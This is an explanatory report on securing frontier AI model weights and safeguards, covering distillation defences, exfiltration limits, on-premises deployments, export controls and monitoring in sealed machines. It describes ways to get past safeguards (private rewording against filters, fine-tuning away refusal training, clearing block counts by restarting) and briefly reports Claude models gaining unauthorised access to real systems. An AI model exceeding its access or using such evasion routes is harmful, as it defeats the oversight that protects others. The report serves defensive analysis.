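Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims in copying a model: high fidelity, which means giving nearly the same output as the original for every input, and high accuracy, which only requires performing as well as the original on a chosen kind of task. People who distill language models mostly want accuracy, which is easier to achieve and is what their customers pay for.

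Anthropic has measured how much a student model gains from seeing the teacher's reasoning. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, which is 8.6 percentage points lower but still a capable result. These scores cover only one skill, and they measure the value of the reasoning rather than how far the student fell short of Claude.

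The number of questions a thief can ask also matters a great deal. In the tests on small image classifiers described earlier, a thief who could ask only a limited number built a poor copy. A company that can ask 151 million questions and already has a strong model to train is in a much better position to copy a model.

Models trained by distillation may come very close to the originals at hacking. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, of distilling the hacking-related capabilities of leading American models. Ruberry reports Anthropic's warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, at hacking. This doesn't show that distillation caused the result, since Z.ai also has its own researchers and data. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure how much Chinese AI as a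 whole owes to distillation.

For a developer worried about misuse, an approximate copy of a model can be almost as bad as a stolen one. A distilled model can help somebody break into a computer even if it knows less than the original about medieval history. Anthropic also complains that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their capabilities.

### Giving away less with each answer

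A developer has to send answers to its users, but it can make them less useful for training another model. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that early evidence suggested new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. The defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which distillers value more than the final answers.

API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 can't edit the record of earlier conversation that they send back to certain Claude models, which blocks one way of extracting the hidden reasoning. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made the request can use the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5. This restriction is a little like giving each pay-TV card its own key, because a copy passed to somebody else is useless. A program also looks for attempts to extract the reasoning, such as a request to translate it into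 another language, and wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and have to pay for the blocked requests.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began. It says these measures cost it money, because distillers are paying customers and it has turned away trillions of tokens of their business. A broadcaster has a clearer incentive to cut off pirates, since a pirate who re-streams pays for one subscription and may take thousands of viewers. Anthropic warns that distillers will move to other developers' models if those are less protected.

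A 99% cut can still leave a lot of data. In a campaign of Alibaba's size, it would leave 1.5 million exchanges, ten times DeepSeek's reported total, and a 90% cut would leave 15 million. Anthropic's figure is for reasoning data, so it doesn't show how much worse the student models became. Anthropic's own test suggests that a student can learn a lot from summaries.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, propose rewriting the model's reasoning before the customer sees it. The rewritten reasoning still makes sense and keeps the correct answer, but a student model trained on it learns less. They also use rewriting to plant a watermark that carries over into the student, so the developer can test a suspected copy for it. Watermarking is closer to traitor tracing than to encryption, and it helps only if the developer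 can act against the company that made the copy.

### Anthropic's delay

The weights can also leak from the developer's own systems, and in November 2026 Anthropic decided that its protection wasn't good enough for its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the next generation of models would need a "higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Alignment here means making a model behave as its developer intends.

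Anthropic therefore postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety-related projects.

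Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay benefits the security of the weights more directly, because nobody can steal the model before it exists and Anthropic has six more weeks to prepare.

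Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the delay. This is reassuring about Anthropic, but it explains the delay without ruling out a theft, and it covers only one company. The leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's miqu involved outsiders who had legitimately received copies, so they don't show that anyone has broken into a leading developer and taken its best model. Anthropic's disclosures don't establish such a theft either, because they concern copying through the API. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the lack of a confirmed case would be only weak evidence that no theft had happened.

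### Insiders and intruders

Developers have to trust some engineers with the weights, because engineers train the model, load it onto machines and repair the software that runs it. An intruder who steals one engineer's password may get the same access without the engineer's knowledge. RAND's SL4 therefore requires further approval before one or two people can reach the weights. If a colleague gives the approval, a dishonest employee has to persuade that colleague, and an intruder has to steal several passwords instead of one.

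An intruder may also learn about a model's design without reaching the weights. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier work in which an attacker who shared a server with a language model could recover the size of each hidden layer. Revealing these sizes is much less serious than losing the weights, but a developer that keeps its designs secret would still want to avoid sharing machines with strangers.

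Some measures that make a developer more accountable also give more people inside access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants every leading developer to give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Somebody could steal an evaluator's laptop or password. The risk should be manageable, since evaluators, like most employees, presumably need to query the model and read internal documents but not copy the weights.

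### Ninety-three days to copy a terabyte

A developer can also assume that an intruder will get in and make it slow to get the weights out. Suppose the model takes up one terabyte and the only link out of its network can carry 1 million bits a second. Copying the weights would take

1,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds

or about 93 days, even if the thief used the whole link and nobody else sent anything. A link 100 times as fast would need only 22 hours. The limit therefore turns a theft that could happen overnight into one that takes three months, during which the developer has a chance to notice.

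In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A thief who needed 93 days to copy a model would use up a quarter to a half of a lead of that size, though a dangerous model would still be dangerous once the copy was complete.

The trouble is that answers have to leave too. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba alone had nearly 3 million exchanges a day with Claude. If each answer contained 500 words of six bytes, that would come to

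3,000,000 × 500 × 6 = 9 billion bytes a day

or about 830,000 bits a second. A single customer would fill most of the link. So a limit this strict could work for a model that only the developer's researchers use, but not for a popular API, which needs a connection fast enough to carry the weights away in hours or less. The developer could let only text through the fast connection and keep everything else on the slow one. It would then have to make sure that nobody could disguise the weights as text.

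Such a limit also has to apply to the combined traffic from all copies of the model. If the developer runs 100 clusters of machines, each with its own slow link, an intruder in all of them could take a different hundredth of the weights from each and finish in 22 hours. The developer also needs locks and searches, because a network limit doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

Six weeks is enough time to close unused accounts, slow down a link or require a second person's approval. The new accelerators that Thiergart and colleagues want for SL5 would take far longer to obtain, because their security features take years to design. When Anthropic starts training in January, it will probably have stricter rules and better monitoring but much the same chips.

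## Where are frontier weights being placed, and what do the laws say?

Anthropic can tighten security at its own sites and on its own networks in six weeks because it controls them. It has less control over machines that a cloud company runs, and even less over a rack in a bank's basement. Developers now put model weights in all of these places, and in 2026 the American and Chinese governments both moved to control where models may go.

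### From the developer's racks to the customer's pocket

A developer has the most control when its own staff run the machines. Customers can buy Claude on these terms even through Amazon. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic runs this service on infrastructure it manages, while AWS handles logins and billing. With Bedrock, AWS operates the software that runs the model and its engineers look after the weights, though users may hardly notice the difference.

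Developers need more computing capacity than they can build themselves, so they keep adding partners. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the cloud company TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years. A partner's site can be well guarded. In September, AWS began offering Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, in GovCloud, a separate part of its cloud for American government agencies and regulated companies (AWS, 2026).

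Some of the new sites are abroad. In December 2025 Amazon described an "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia with up to 150,000 AI chips, in a data centre that the Saudi company HUMAIN is building for it. AWS supplies the infrastructure, but HUMAIN owns the building, and any police who came with a warrant would answer to the Saudi government.

Machines in customers' buildings come next, and then phones and laptops. The counts in the table are rough because developers don't usually publish where they keep their weights.

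| Placement | Who can open the rack or device | How many sites | Who updates the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centres | The developer's staff, and the landlord's if it rents the building | Few | The developer |
| Cloud partner | The cloud company's staff | More, and rising with each new partner | The cloud company, or the developer if it runs its own service there |
| Site abroad | The cloud company's staff and the local owner's | Few so far, but some are very large | Usually the cloud company |
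| Customer's building | The customer, any landlord, and the company that services the machines | Three interested organisations named for Claude | AWS, in Amazon's offer |
| Phone or laptop | Its owner | Millions | The manufacturer, if the owner accepts the update |

### What Amazon puts in the building

AWS AI Factories, Amazon's product for customers' buildings, dates from December 2025, a year before Claude became part of it. Amazon and EconoTimes say that the customer supplies only space and power, as does Сизов (2026) in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, writes that companies only have to provide "the physical data center hardware", which would make the customer the owner of the machines. But Wheatley also lists the customer's contribution as facilities, power and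 network connections, so the phrase about hardware was probably loose wording.

AWS says in its FAQ that the machines are the same kind it uses in its own cloud regions and that it delivers and manages them "end to end". AWS presumably owns them, though it doesn't say so outright. *Claude On Premises* (KBY Technologies, 2026) advises customers to ask what happens to the hardware if they leave, which the developer should also want to know. Guillou and Giachetti held that a smartcard must remain the operator's property even in the viewer's home, and the argument is stronger for a rack that holds another company's weights.

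AWS authorises only its own personnel to operate the installation. A customer can ask that the local staff have a particular nationality or security clearance. If the customer leases the room from a co-location company, which rents out data centre space, the landlord's employees may also have keys to the building. KBY Technologies points out that AWS's staff and the customer's share the premises and that someone has to set rules for access and escorts. An authorisation rule helps decide who is at fault, but it doesn't physically prevent anyone from opening the rack.

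The customer can choose Claude Opus, Sonnet or Haiku. Fable is available only in some countries, according to Cornelißen, and the more restricted Mythos is not on the list. Fable is Anthropic's strongest general model but the least widely distributed of its general models, possibly because of export rules, security or a shortage of chips.

AWS also promises OpenAI models on its product page, with all the computation in the customer's data centre, but doesn't name them there. OpenAI (2026) says developers can use Astra and its other frontier models on Bedrock in the cloud. Business Quarter describes the on-premises models as proprietary, which probably means closed OpenAI models. But OpenAI has also published some open-weight models, so a customer would want to know which ones are included.

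It is also unclear whether Claude is running on any customer's premises yet. Amazon names three organisations that are "looking to bring Claude on-premises": the Turkish bank Akbank, Brazil's state-controlled energy company Petrobras, and Forlex, a Brazilian company that makes software for law firms. Wheatley writes as if Akbank were already using it, but Amazon's more cautious wording fits the timetable better. AWS needs three to six months after the customer hands over a finished room, so a room handed over on the day of the announcement would be ready between March and June 2027. A customer that already had an AI Factory could start sooner.

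### The link back to Amazon's cloud

An AI Factory remains attached to a "parent" region, one of the groups of data centres that make up Amazon's public cloud. Administrators manage it through that region's ordinary website and APIs, and it appears in their accounts beside Amazon's other data centres. The questions, answers and computation, which AWS calls the data plane, stay in the building unless the customer chooses to connect them to an outside service.

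This link is the return path that the satellite broadcaster lacked. AWS can update the machines through its management systems, and Cornelißen reports that new models reach AI Factories when they appear in the cloud regions. Anthropic could presumably withdraw a model from a customer through AWS without sending anyone to the site. Neither company describes running an AI Factory with no outside connection, so Claude might not keep working for long if the link were cut.

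### What Nitro v7 is supposed to keep out

Nitro is AWS's hardware and firmware for networking, storage and isolation. Version 7 provides what Amazon calls "Zero Operator Access" for Nvidia's GPUs and for Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. AWS says Nitro gives its staff and systems no way to log in to the host machines or read the memory or encrypted storage of the virtual machines on them. Amazon also says that model providers can't see customers' content.

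These promises protect the customer's secrets from AWS and Anthropic. The developer needs a different promise, that the customer can't get at the weights.

When AWS described Nitro in 2024, it said one goal was to prevent itself from accessing customers' AI data, including their model weights (AWSInsider, 2024). Another was to let customers block their own access to their data. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes how to set up a virtual machine that even the customer's administrators can't enter.

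AWS therefore has the parts it would need to keep a customer's administrators away from Claude's weights. With Bedrock, those administrators should have no reason to log in to the machines that run the model anyway, because they only send it requests. A customer who opens the rack is harder to stop, and neither AWS's FAQ nor its product page mentions protecting the weights from such a customer. The product page's statement that "no one, including AWS" can access "your sensitive AI workloads" is plainly a promise to the customer about its own data, although taken literally it covers the customer too.

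Cornelißen found no statement about who owns the weights, and none saying that the customer can take them away. The omission may be deliberate, since a company gains little by publishing details of its defences. Amazon does say that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, which very likely cover the weights. According to Сизов, Amazon also cites Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic allowed Claude on customers' premises for the first time.

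None of the four physical attacks described earlier targeted Nitro, so they don't show that it would fail. But the claims for version 7 are Amazon's own, and Cornelißen looked for an independent check of them and found none. An outside company did check the earlier promise about Nitro.

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, introduced Nitro v7 mainly as a faster card. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, gives its bandwidth as 1.6 trillion bits a second, four times that of version 6. At that speed a terabyte of weights would take

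8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,600,000,000,000 bits per second = 5 seconds

to pass through one card. This is excellent for running a large model across many machines. It also means that any limit on copying the weights has to come from somewhere else, such as a slow connection out of the building. AWS advertises the AI Factory's links to the customer's network and to the parent region as high-bandwidth, so Anthropic would have to ask for a limit separately.

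### Google's offline Gemini and Cohere's Model Vault

Google put a closed model in customers' buildings before Amazon did. In 2025 it began offering Gemini on its Distributed Cloud, including an air-gapped version, which has no connection to the internet or to Google's own cloud. Intelligence agencies and armed forces want this version because it has no outside connection through which data could leak. For the same reason, Google can't send an air-gapped machine an order to stop. It could make the machine require a new code periodically, delivered by hand, much as Canal-Plus mailed a monthly code to the owners of its Discret 1 decoders.

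Model Vault, from the Canadian developer Cohere, gives each customer a separate installation of Cohere's models in the cloud. A version introduced in September 2026 uses confidential computing, combining Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP on the CPU with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). Cohere says each answer comes with an attestation, and it plans to publish the software that runs the models.

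This is better evidence than a promise alone, though Kerner found it unclear whether the checks run on every request or only when the machine starts. The design also depends on Intel and AMD technology that researchers have defeated with cheap equipment. That weakness would matter much more for the weights if Cohere used the design in customers' buildings.

### When is a model an export?

Moving weights to another country can require a government's permission. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with exceptions for companies from allied countries. In May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

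On 12 June 2026 the department used a faster method, an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter to Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export of its Mythos and Fable models, or any transfer to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The law firm described the controls as unprecedented in covering access to the models as well as the models themselves.

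Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Two weeks later, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick had allowed an approved list of organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. DW describes those organisations as a small group of American cybersecurity firms.

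On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), so Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to several conditions, including looking for security problems and dealing with them proactively.

In December 2026, neither the 2025 rule nor the June letter stops Anthropic from installing Claude in Brazil or Türkiye, though ordinary sanctions and restrictions on particular buyers still apply. The department could also quickly send another letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic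 “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time that the government had not published the letter either. A company planning an installation that will take six months to build can't look up a rule issued in an unpublished letter.

China has proposed narrower controls. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had been talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Silicon Sands News (2026), an investors' newsletter that summarises the report, says the ideas included keeping the most capable systems in China. The commerce ministry's draft of 16 October lists 23 AI technologies for export control. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and APIs. Technology that is already public is exempt.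 The list is not final, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must meanwhile register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

| | US rule of January 2025 | US letter of June 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Draft, with advance registration |
| Models | Closed models above a training threshold | Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Models that use listed technologies |
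| Putting the model on a machine abroad | Licence, with exceptions | Licence | Controlled |
| Letting foreigners use it through an API | Not covered | Licence | Not covered |

Under the Chinese draft, a company could answer questions from Brazil on a server in Shanghai without a licence, but might need one to put the same model in a Brazilian data centre. Like the pay-TV comparison, the draft distinguishes people who receive only the output from people who have the secret on their premises. This distinction is sensible if the government's main worry is theft, but it doesn't address a foreign user who gets dangerous help from the answers, or a rival who trains a model on them. The June letter covered those cases, but Anthropic could comply only by cutting off all its customers.

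An on-premises installation would also make such a letter harder to obey. Anthropic could end access to its API remotely. If the weights were on a disk in São Paulo, AWS could probably stop the machine remotely too, but a copy would remain in Brazil until somebody erased or collected it.

### Why customers want the machine nearby

Customers who ask for a local machine mostly want to keep their data on site. Forlex's co-chief executive, Daniel Bichuetti, says on AWS's product page that Brazilian law firms have strict duties of confidentiality, so many need to keep clients' files in their own data centres. Petrobras cites regulatory requirements, and Akbank is subject to Turkish rules on where data may be kept.

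Some companies with no such rules also worry about what AI providers keep. Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, describes this as growing "paranoia". Kerner reports that the restrictions followed a change in Anthropic's data retention policy. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models, and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton barred Anthropic's models from its proprietary cybersecurity work. In a separate dispute, OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model with part of a famous problem. Customers cannot easily check that a provider has deleted their data as promised. An AI Factory offers more assurance because the data never has to leave the customer's premises.

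Governments also worry about being cut off, as the 18 days in June 2026 showed they could be. A foreign ministry that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost access overnight because of an American decision it had no part in. It might also worry about the CLOUD Act, an American law that can require companies to hand over data they control, even if it is held abroad. Cornelißen says AWS and Anthropic leave open how the law would apply to machines that AWS says it can't read.

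An AI Factory does little to ease a customer's fear of being cut off, because AWS still runs the machine and Anthropic still decides which models to offer. Cornelißen compares it to bringing the cage into one's own house while AWS and Anthropic keep the key. A developer that hopes to withdraw a model from a customer who misuses it should want this dependence, so the customer and the developer can reasonably want opposite things.

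A customer that wants real independence can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Amazon released one, Ergo, in the same week as the Claude announcement. Gupta reports in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that Ergo is weaker than the best closed models and costs more for a company to host itself, and that businesses are accepting both drawbacks to keep their data in house.

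These downloads give Anthropic a commercial reason to take the risk. Сизов notes that companies are increasingly adopting open models they can run on their own hardware, and AI Factories let Claude compete in buildings where a closed model otherwise couldn't run. But a government that mainly fears a repeat of June may still prefer the weaker open model, because once it has downloaded the weights, a letter from Washington can't switch them off.

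## What happens to safeguards when the model runs on the customer's site?

A pay-TV smartcard checks only whether a household has the right to watch. An AI developer also has to worry about what a paying customer does with the model. A bank may be entitled to use Claude and still employ someone who wants help breaking into another bank.

Developers limit this kind of misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering questions and answers, looking for suspicious patterns in the traffic, and restricting or closing accounts. If the model moves to a customer's building, some of these safeguards can go with it inside the TEE. Others stop working unless somebody outside can still see the traffic.

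### Which safeguards can travel

A filter is usually a second, smaller model that scores how dangerous each question or answer is, and its threshold is the score at which it blocks the exchange. The developer wants to keep both the filter and the threshold secret, because someone who had them could test dangerous requests on a private copy until one passed. The developer can encrypt them and send them to the trusted execution environment (TEE), just as it does with the main model's weights.

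Hidden instructions are text that the developer places before every conversation to steer the model's behaviour. The developer can send them encrypted too, but the model processes them along with each question, and users often get models to repeat them. They are therefore likely to leak wherever the model runs.

Developers use unpublished tests to check, for example, whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Training a model on the test questions would make its score unreliable. But developers run these tests before release, so they have no reason to send them to customers.

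| Secret or control | Can it work inside a sealed machine? | What changes at the customer's site |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes, as part of the weights | Little, while the weights stay sealed |
| Filters and thresholds | Yes, encrypted | The customer can test them in private |
| Hidden instructions | Yes, encrypted | Little, since they may leak anywhere |
| Unpublished tests | No need, since the developer keeps them | Nothing |
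| Monitoring records | Yes, the machine can store them | Outsiders see them only if the customer agrees |
| Comparing traffic from different customers | No | The developer loses this unless the sites send out alerts |
| Updating or withdrawing the model | Only with a connection or a renewal deadline | The customer can delay it by cutting the connection |

Even a filter that stays secret is weaker when the customer can test it in private. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

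1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

or about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. A company that serves the model through its own API can see the failed attempts pile up and close the account. On the customer's site, nobody outside may know about them.

### Running a sealed model, and having its weights

As long as the TEE is secure, the customer can ask the model anything and switch the machine off, but can't remove the filters or retrain the model. A customer that extracts the weights can run them in its own software, with no filters, hidden instructions or records. The only safeguard left is the refusal training, which is part of the weights.

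Researchers have repeatedly found that a little further training can undo a model's refusal training, at a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. People have published altered versions of many open-weight models that answer requests the originals refused.

Refusals are probably harder to make durable than the fingerprints described earlier, some of which survived further training almost perfectly. A thief can see at once whether the model still refuses and can keep training it until it stops, but can't check whether a fingerprint is gone without knowing the secret question.

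Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes less. This seems more promising against biological weapons than against hacking, because repairing software takes much the same knowledge as attacking it.

Sealing the weights isn't enough to protect the safeguards if the customer can adapt the model inside the TEE. Many companies want to train a model on their own documents, and the sealed module that RAND proposed for SL5 would allow limited further training. A customer could use that training to weaken the model's refusals without reading the weights. The developer would have to test each adapted version before the machine put it into use.

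### What attestation shows about a filter

The developer can release the key only to a loader that runs the filter. It writes the loader to pass every question and every answer through the filter. The filter's weights and threshold arrive later as data, which the measurement of the loader doesn't cover, so the loader also has to check their hashes. A customer that removes the filter from the loader gets no key, and if it swaps in a weaker filter, the hashes won't match and the loader stops.

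A valid attestation then shows that the approved filter was in place, provided that nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key, but not that the filter works well. The Agentic AI Foundation's article makes this point about approved software in general, and it matters more for a filter, which has to classify requests that its designers never saw. Attestation also can't show who typed a question or what they did with the answer.

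The customer can use attestation too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want users to be able to confirm that the program handling their data doesn't save or log it in a way that allows access later. Monitoring depends on such logs, so the customer would have to agree to an exception. The customer could read the program's source code to see what the machine records and sends out.

In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that attestation and confidential computing can support strong safeguards without employees routinely reading customers' data. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, also calls this an open area of exploration.

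### Thirty days of records

A filter that checks one exchange at a time can miss an attack split into many harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so the company has to keep the data long enough to compare them. Anthropic began keeping business customers' exchanges for 30 days with Claude Fable 5. The rule also applied to Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

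Anthropic says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of it came through logins stolen from business customers. Records can also show when the model itself misbehaves. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on these terms because their lawyers and bankers handle material that few people may see. Anthropic therefore designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Its automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, while the records can stay in the customer's own cloud account. A customer quoted in the announcement, apparently from Wells Fargo, says, "We keep custody of our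 data while Anthropic operates the detection."

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, the system encrypts exchanges that a filter flags, along with sampled ones, and writes them to the customer's storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index but no copies of the exchanges.

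Under Amazon Bedrock's standard terms, AWS does the monitoring, as the host. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS stores all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and doesn't share it with Anthropic.

| | Fable on Bedrock, standard terms | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | AWS | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's storage |
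| Who may read flagged exchanges | AWS staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the developer learns | AWS doesn't share the records with it | Anthropic's systems find the pattern and send the alert to the customer | The category and severity of the alert |

The two newer systems differ most in who can act on an alert. Anthropic's system alerts the customer, who is the right party to warn if a thief has stolen an employee's login. But if the customer's own management is behind the misuse, the alert goes to the culprit, and the announcement describes no separate alert to Anthropic's staff. OpenAI's staff can't read the exchange either, but they receive an alert and can decide whether to restrict the account.

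OpenAI also reserves the right to end zero retention for a particular customer, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read the exchanges that its filters flag. A developer whose model runs in the customer's building would need a similar right in the contract, and a way to collect the records if the customer refused to hand them over.

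Competition makes it harder to insist on data retention. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* describes OpenAI's offer as a competitive move against Anthropic. AWS has exempted customers eligible for Anthropic's new system from all data retention until 31 December 2026. The comparison over time that Anthropic considers necessary is presumably missing for those Bedrock customers for now.

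### What the companies say about on-premises and classified use

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains in these announcements how monitoring would work in a customer's own building. Anthropic's announcement lists the cloud services that will support its new system, and it came out before Claude was available in AWS AI Factories. OpenAI's announcement covers records kept on the customer's infrastructure, but not a model running there. AWS's description of abuse detection doesn't mention AI Factories.

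Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) says customers get the same Bedrock APIs and capabilities as in the cloud, and these may include the automated checks. Anthropic's staff can't read the prompts, but it is unclear whether AWS would store or review flagged prompts on site, and who would receive an alert.

The loss may be smaller than it appears, because even in the cloud, AWS lists 30-day storage for only two Claude models, Fable 5 and 5.1, and most on-premises use will probably involve other models. Anthropic also knows who its on-premises customers are, so distillation through networks of thousands of fraudulent accounts, which it has found before, is less of a worry. The remaining risks include dishonest employees, stolen logins, and a government that wants to use the model in ways its contract forbids.

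In explaining its agreement with the US Department of War (the current name of the Defense Department) on classified work, OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field. It also said its own security-cleared staff would stay involved. OpenAI would run and update the filters itself, which it said would let it verify independently that the department kept to the agreed limits. OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, considered this more enforceable than earlier agreements, including Anthropic's original contract.

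AWS promises OpenAI models for AI Factories. They would run in a data centre, not on a device in the field, so the offer doesn't contradict what OpenAI said about the department. But OpenAI's argument depended on it running the safeguards itself. That argument would apply in a customer's building only if OpenAI, or AWS on its behalf, controlled the filters and received the alerts.

### Counting flags inside the machine

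One possible compromise is to run the filters in the TEE and have the same program count how often they block each user. Locking out a user after ten blocked requests, much as a bank card locks after several wrong PINs, would reduce the attacker's chance of success in the earlier example from near certainty to about 10%. The attacker could still borrow a colleague's account, so the program should also count blocks across the whole site.

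The count of blocked requests also has to survive a restart, or a customer could clear it by switching the machine off and on. The key service could store the count, since the machine has to contact the service after a restart anyway. If the machine also had to report its count each time it renewed its authorisation, a customer who had to renew daily could hide at most about a day's blocked requests.

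Such alerts need not contain much information. With 16 categories of misuse and four levels of severity, there are 64 possible alerts, so each one carries 6 bits. A 500-word question, at six bytes a word, has 24,000 bits. But several hacking alerts from a bank in one night could still suggest that the bank was investigating a break-in it had not yet announced.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose 10,000 employees each make 20 requests a day and the filter wrongly flags one request in 1,000:

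10,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 200 false alarms a day

A category and a severity aren't enough for the developer to tell which alarms matter. Somebody has to read the exchanges, and under this arrangement only the customer's staff can. Many of the false alarms would probably come from the customer's security team, whose members routinely ask about break-ins and would soon be locked out.

The filters also need updating. When somebody finds a way around a filter on an API, the developer can replace the filter for all its customers at once. With sealed machines, the developer has to send the new filter to every site and stop approving the old one. At a site with no outside connection, somebody has to deliver the update by hand, and until then the customer can keep using the weakness.

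Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for private safeguards. If a false alarm locks a hospital's model, the developer can't see the request that caused it. OpenAI lets customers share the relevant exchanges when they appeal, and a hospital could probably do this after removing patients' names. An intelligence agency might not be allowed to share anything, and the developer would then have to decide whether to unlock the model on the agency's word.
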